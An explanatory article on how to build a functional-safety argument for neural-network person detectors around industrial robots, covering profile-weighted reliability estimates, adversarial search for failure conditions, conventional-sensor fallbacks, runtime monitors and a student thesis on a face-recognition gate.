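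Measuring β for any pair of detectors requires counting their joint misses in operation, which are hard to observe. The controller can log every entry in which only one detector reports a person, so single misses are easy to find. When both detectors miss someone, the log records an empty floor. Suppose that in a million entries each network misses 100 people, and that 50 of them are the same people. The log then contains 50 disagreements in each direction. Two independent networks that each miss one person in 20,000, half the true rate, would produce the same record. To distinguish the two cases, the plant again needs an independent record of every entry, for example from a light curtain.

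## How can a safety argument use both kinds of evidence?

Suppose the developers of the robot cell's detector have recorded several hundred thousand entries without a miss. They also have images and printed patterns that defeat it. The assessor expects both in the *safety argument*, a document that starts with the claim that the cell is safe enough, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. The developers can calculate a failure rate that takes both kinds of evidence into account, use the attacks to find situations that need a remedy, or change the design so that the PL no longer depends on the network.

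### Robustness weighted by use

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the space of all inputs into small regions. For each region *i* they estimate λᵢ, the probability that the network errs on a random input from it, and Opᵢ, the probability that the next input in use falls into it. The error probability for the whole network is then

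$$\lambda = \sum_i \text{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

A computer estimates λᵢ by generating slight variations of a picture and counting the detector's errors, while Opᵢ comes from recordings of normal use. A successful attack shows only that λᵢ is above zero in one region. If people in the plant never look like the pictures in that region, Opᵢ is zero and the attack adds nothing to the sum.

An invented example with three regions shows how much the totals depend on the profile. It uses whole entries instead of single images, so the totals can be compared with the PL d limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ misses per entry.

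| How people enter | Probability of a miss | Share in plant A | Contribution in plant A | Share in plant B | Contribution in plant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking upright | 10⁻⁸ | 90% | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 90% | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Carrying a box | 10⁻⁶ | 9% | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.99% | 10⁻⁷ |
| Crouching | 10⁻³ | 1% | 10⁻⁵ | 0.01% | 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | | | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The same network exceeds the limit fortyfold in plant A and meets it in plant B. A robustness score that weighted the three regions equally would be 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ in both plants.

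Plant B passes only narrowly. If 0.015% of the people who enter were crouching instead of 0.01%, the total would exceed the limit. To rule that out with 95% confidence, somebody would have to note the posture of roughly a quarter of a million people. This is far less work than testing 12 million entries, and nobody has to check whether the detector found each person.

The difficulty is now with people who walk upright. Showing that the detector misses them with a probability of 10⁻⁸ would require observing 300 million entries. A computer can test that many variations of recorded pictures, but every variation of one picture shows the same person in the same coat. Such a test provides evidence about the effect of noise, but little about whether the detector will miss the next visitor.

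### How large should a region be?

Zhao and colleagues assume that inputs are spread evenly within each region. Suppose the detector in the example never misses crouching people in the open but misses 0.2% of those behind a trolley. A tester who draws equally from both groups gets the 10⁻³ in the table. If nine out of ten crouching people in plant B are behind the trolley and the rest are in the open, the true miss rate is 1.8 × 10⁻³, the total rises to 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and the plant fails to meet the target.

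Smaller regions would reduce this error, but their number soon becomes impractically large. For a picture with 3,072 values, halving the width of every region multiplies the number of regions by 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵.

The regions also can't be too large, because the right answer has to be the same throughout each one. Zhao and colleagues rely on an earlier observation that pictures of different classes in common datasets always lie some minimum distance apart. That is plausible for pictures of frogs and ships, but people come into a camera's view gradually, and a frame with the tip of a boot at its edge is almost identical to one of an empty floor. Frames with and without a person may therefore have no minimum distance between them.

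Most regions contain no recorded picture and so have no label, and for these the method takes the network's own majority answer as correct. If the network misses a crouching worker in every variation of a scene that no one has photographed, the method treats the floor as empty and counts no errors. Persistent misses like this dominate the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong where a network does worse than guessing, and suggest that people label such regions, which requires finding them first.

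### What the method has produced so far

The researchers tried the method on an artificial task, in which a network classifies points in a square, and on two collections of pictures.

| Data | Error on the test set | Average error over the regions, all weighted equally | Average error weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
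| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

They could test all 62,500 regions of the square. For the pictures, they compressed each one to 8 or 16 numbers and then tested only the most used regions, 170,000 for the digits and 23,000 for the photographs. To be cautious, they suggest testing until the regions cover, for example, 99% of use, and counting the rest as errors. The estimated error rate could then never fall below 1%, which is 40,000 times the limit for PL d.

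The error rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower than the 23.4% for photographs. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, develop the method further and allow each colour value of a CIFAR-10 photograph to change by up to 0.1, or about 25 of 255 steps. They choose this limit because the right answer should stay the same after a change of that size. A camera in good light produces much weaker noise, so many of the errors they count would never occur there. However, the method can miss errors in unlabelled regions.

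For the points in the square, both papers give an estimate of 0.4891% and an upper confidence limit of 0.4899%. That limit fits their formula only if the number they list as the variance is actually the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the limit should be about 0.9%.

Their formula also treats a region without observed errors as perfectly safe, with no uncertainty. Mu and Lim (2024), in *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification*, warn that approximate methods can overlook critical adversarial inputs and so overstate robustness. They use the exact binomial test instead, which still allows an error rate of up to 0.3% after 1,000 error-free samples.

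Dong and colleagues make the method practical for larger images by drawing recorded images at random, testing the neighbourhood of each, and weighting the results by the profile. If the recordings already reflect real use, as the method assumes, this appears to count the profile twice. A posture a hundred times rarer than another appears a hundredth as often in the sample and then gets about a hundredth of the weight, so the rare situations that cause persistent misses would almost vanish from the result.

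Dong and colleagues applied the method to YOLOv3 on a simulated underwater vehicle, which had to recognise six objects such as a pipe and its docking cage, and on a real wheeled robot, which had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training improved the weighted estimate for the underwater vehicle. On the wheeled robot, it reduced mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that such a loss can make the network less reliable overall. A score based only on resistance to attacks would not have reflected this loss, so the weighted estimate is useful for comparing networks, although nobody should enter it in a PFH calculation.

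The assessment covers only whether the network names an object correctly. Dong and colleagues leave the object's position, detection timing and tracking to later work, and for simplicity they removed images with more than one kind of label. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) addresses a task closer to the cell's. It uses local tests to estimate how a fixed detector behaves over a whole distribution of images at different confidence thresholds.

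### Attacks as a search tool

The developers can also claim, more modestly, that they have searched hard for conditions that defeat the detector and dealt with every one they found. Each successful attack is then a candidate triggering condition, and they have to ask whether anything in the factory could produce it.

Most changes to individual pixels would fail that test, so it makes sense to search among conditions that vary in a factory. For example, a program could draw the shadow of a window grille across recorded frames and adjust the width, angle and darkness of the stripes to minimise the detector's confidence. Suppose the search shows that certain broad stripes make the detector miss a person in grey overalls. A tester can reproduce those stripes on the real floor with a lamp and a cardboard grille. If the detector still finds the person, the failure was probably a product of the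 simulation. If it misses them, the developers have found a failure that sunlight could cause.

Designers can remove the problem with more training images or a second kind of sensor, or exclude it by requiring blinds on the windows. They can seldom count it in the failure rate at PL d, because the rate stays below the limit only if the condition is very rare or very weak.

Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, carried out such a search with formal proofs instead of attacks. With the aircraft maker Airbus, they checked whether noise, brightness, contrast and some combinations of these could change the output of a network that recognises objects on runways. The network was considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast. They cut the number of checks by nearly 60%, partly because a proof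 for a wide range of brightness also covers every narrower range within it, and a failure in a narrow range also counts for every wider range that contains it. A result like this would give developers of a person detector a reason to examine camera noise before lighting.

Conditions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) combines extreme surroundings with adversarial objects and measures how well a group of networks detects a stop sign as a car drives towards it. In some combinations, the average confidence rose and fell erratically during the approach instead of growing steadily. Testers of the robot cell should therefore film a person's whole approach and not assume that someone detected at three metres will also be detected at two. Ten conditions at five strengths each give almost ten million combinations,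 which is too many to test in practice, so the testers need a program that searches for the dangerous ones.

Kurzidem and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS search by hand for scenes that defeat common detectors, in a laboratory that imitates a production hall. They record more such scenes and try again with other detectors. Because boxes can hide people from a camera, they mounted three cameras on the ceiling, so that two can make up for one whose view is blocked. If no remedy works, their development cycle lets them renegotiate the safety requirement, which for a factory might mean a slower robot or a smaller area of use.

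They also suggest stating robustness as a requirement. In their example, noise with an L1 norm (the sum of all changes) below 0.001 may cause at most 0.01% new errors. This combines a limit on the size of a disturbance with a limit on how often it may do harm, but the numbers would need changing. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a total change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step in a single value, which is too small for an ordinary eight-bit image to represent.

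### When does the search end?

Developers who stop finding new conditions may have run out of ideas while some conditions remain undiscovered. They can roughly estimate how many remain by having two teams search separately and comparing the results, much as biologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. If one team finds 20 conditions, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 of these, so about five remain. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious conditions, and the estimate does not measure how often the remaining conditions occur.

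An assessor also cannot get a frequency from a qualitative risk table. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) assesses crafted inputs, unfamiliar objects and changed data for automated driving, and derives a safety goal for each weakness. Under one of the schemes it applies, an unfamiliar object that makes the network fail gets a medium rating because it is a "rare input". Such a rating can help developers set priorities, but it could mean one entry in a thousand or one in a million, and that difference determines whether the detector meets PL d.

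The search therefore complements a test on recorded entries but cannot replace it. The search should come first, because retraining the network would weaken the evidence from entries already counted. The developers would search, apply the remedies and freeze the network's parameters, then count entries to bound how often the network fails in ways the search missed. If they found another dangerous condition during the count, they would have to either retrain the network or exclude the condition with a rule for the plant, which would leave the network and the count intact.

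### Taking the network out of the rated function

The developers can avoid most of these difficulties by using a conventional sensor to achieve the PL. Suppose a laser scanner covers the floor around the robot and stops it when anything comes too close. The camera covers the area further out, and the network slows the robot when it detects somebody approaching, so the scanner seldom has to stop it abruptly. The developers can then claim that the scanner protects people whether or not the network works. Their evidence is the scanner's failure rate and the tests of what it can detect, which a printed shirt doesn't affect.

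The designer must size the scanner's zone for a robot at full speed, because the network may miss a person and leave the robot running fast. The network therefore makes the work run more smoothly but doesn't save floor space, which the plant may also have wanted.

This argument holds as long as the network can only add stops or reduce speed, but it fails if the network can prevent a stop. Suppose 20 automated carts pass the robot every hour, and the scanner stops the robot for each of them. To avoid these stops, the designer lets the network override the scanner when it sees a cart and no person. If somebody walks beside one cart in a hundred, and the network misses one in a thousand of these people, the cell fails to protect somebody 2 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour. That is 200 times the limit for PL d, however good the scanner is.

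This conflict arises in the Fraunhofer project, where a robot arm is supposed to stop for people but keep working when an automated cart comes near. Kurzidem and colleagues added a conventional motion detector as a fallback, but it responds to anything that moves, including carts. If the controller ignored every movement that the network attributed to a cart, neither the network nor the motion detector would protect a person whom the network mistook for one.

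*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes the same limit in cars. For a mobile robot in a factory, it is enough to compare the braking distance with the distance a laser measures to the nearest obstacle. A car has to brake hard for a pedestrian but perhaps only slow down for another vehicle, and a simple laser signal does not distinguish between them. Stopping for everything would be safe but make the car nearly useless.

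### What can a runtime monitor catch?

A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks during operation whether the network's answers can be trusted and brings the machine to a safe state if they can't. Many monitors flag images that differ from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues argue that a tester should instead measure how many wrong answers a monitor catches, because unfamiliar images are not always dangerous and familiar ones are not always safe. Their survey distinguishes several kinds of threat, which the table applies to the robot cell.

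| Threat | Example in the robot cell | What a monitor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed image | Sensor fault, steam, poor light | Signal processing or a second network can detect the disturbance, depending on its strength |
| Unknown kind of object | A machine that the network never learned | Reject uncertain answers, though networks can be confident and wrong |
| Known object with an unfamiliar look | A worker in a fire protection suit | Noise removal and a backup sensor do not help; looking for faces instead of whole bodies might |
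| Error on a familiar kind of image | An ordinary worker whom the network overlooks | A check for unfamiliar images has nothing to notice |
| Adversarial input | The visitor's printed shirt | Generic monitors are likely to fail, so it needs a specific one |

Monitors seem best suited to disturbances that affect the whole image. They have more trouble with the worker in the suit and the visitor in the shirt, whom the detector may miss in every frame. (The remark about backup sensors presumably means a second sensor of the same kind, since a laser scanner does not depend on what clothes usually look like.)

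A monitor can support part of the safety argument only if it catches nearly all of the network's misses. If the network misses one entrant in 10,000 and the cell needs PL d, the monitor may fail to catch at most one in 400 of those misses. Demonstrating this takes about 1,200 misses, all of which the monitor must catch, so the test is no shorter than for the network alone. The same is true of two redundant networks.

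### The Chalmers gate

Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) built a face recognition system that controls a gate in front of a rotating machine. They describe it in *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, their bachelor thesis at Chalmers University of Technology with the Swedish research institute RISE. The design seems to limit how much safety depends on the network. If the network recognises an authorised person with at least 95% confidence, the gate unlocks and the machine switches to a low-energy mode. Otherwise, the gate stays locked. The dangerous failure is unlocking the gate for an unauthorised person.

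The thesis calls the network advisory because fixed control logic makes the final decision. But that logic uses only the network's answer and confidence, so if the network classifies a stranger as a colleague with high confidence, the gate opens. If the logic also required a valid badge, that error alone would not open the gate. The students note that their system lacks redundancy and independent monitoring.

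Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson trained the network on 1,800 images from one camera: 1,500 of three people and 300 in a class called "unknown", which they describe as background, objects and noise. The best version classified an average of 97.6% of the test images correctly over five training runs. Removing both colour and background reduced this to 86.5%. They point out that these figures may be too optimistic because all the test images came from the same collection as the training images.

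The students recognise that accuracy is also the wrong measure for the gate. They want at most 1% of unauthorised people to get in. Even a perfect result on the roughly 30 "unknown" test images would only show that the rate is below about 10%, and few if any of those images can have shown a stranger's face. The network has to assign every face to one of its classes, and the students warn that it may do so with high confidence for somebody who was not in its training data.

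Their target would not be enough even if the network met it. They expect ten uses a year and calculate that a 1% rate means one wrongful entry in ten years, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. They assign PL c to the gate function, and the limit for PL c is 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

The safety argument also assumes that nobody tries to manipulate the system from outside. It therefore does not cover a person who holds a photograph of an authorised colleague up to the camera, although this is probably the first thing that someone without access would try. The students present their work as a conceptual study, not a product ready for certification. It is valuable mainly for its documents, which trace each hazard to a safety function, a requirement and a test, so that a reader can see where evidence is missing.

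A buyer can ask the same questions about any certificate for a camera system that uses AI. "PL d" could refer to the electronics that run the network, to a conventional sensor in the same housing, or to the network's detection of people. Only a rating of the last kind limits how often the network may miss somebody. For such a rating, the buyer also needs to know which postures and clothes the tests included, how many entries an hour the figure assumes, and whether the certificate remains valid after the manufacturer retrains the network.
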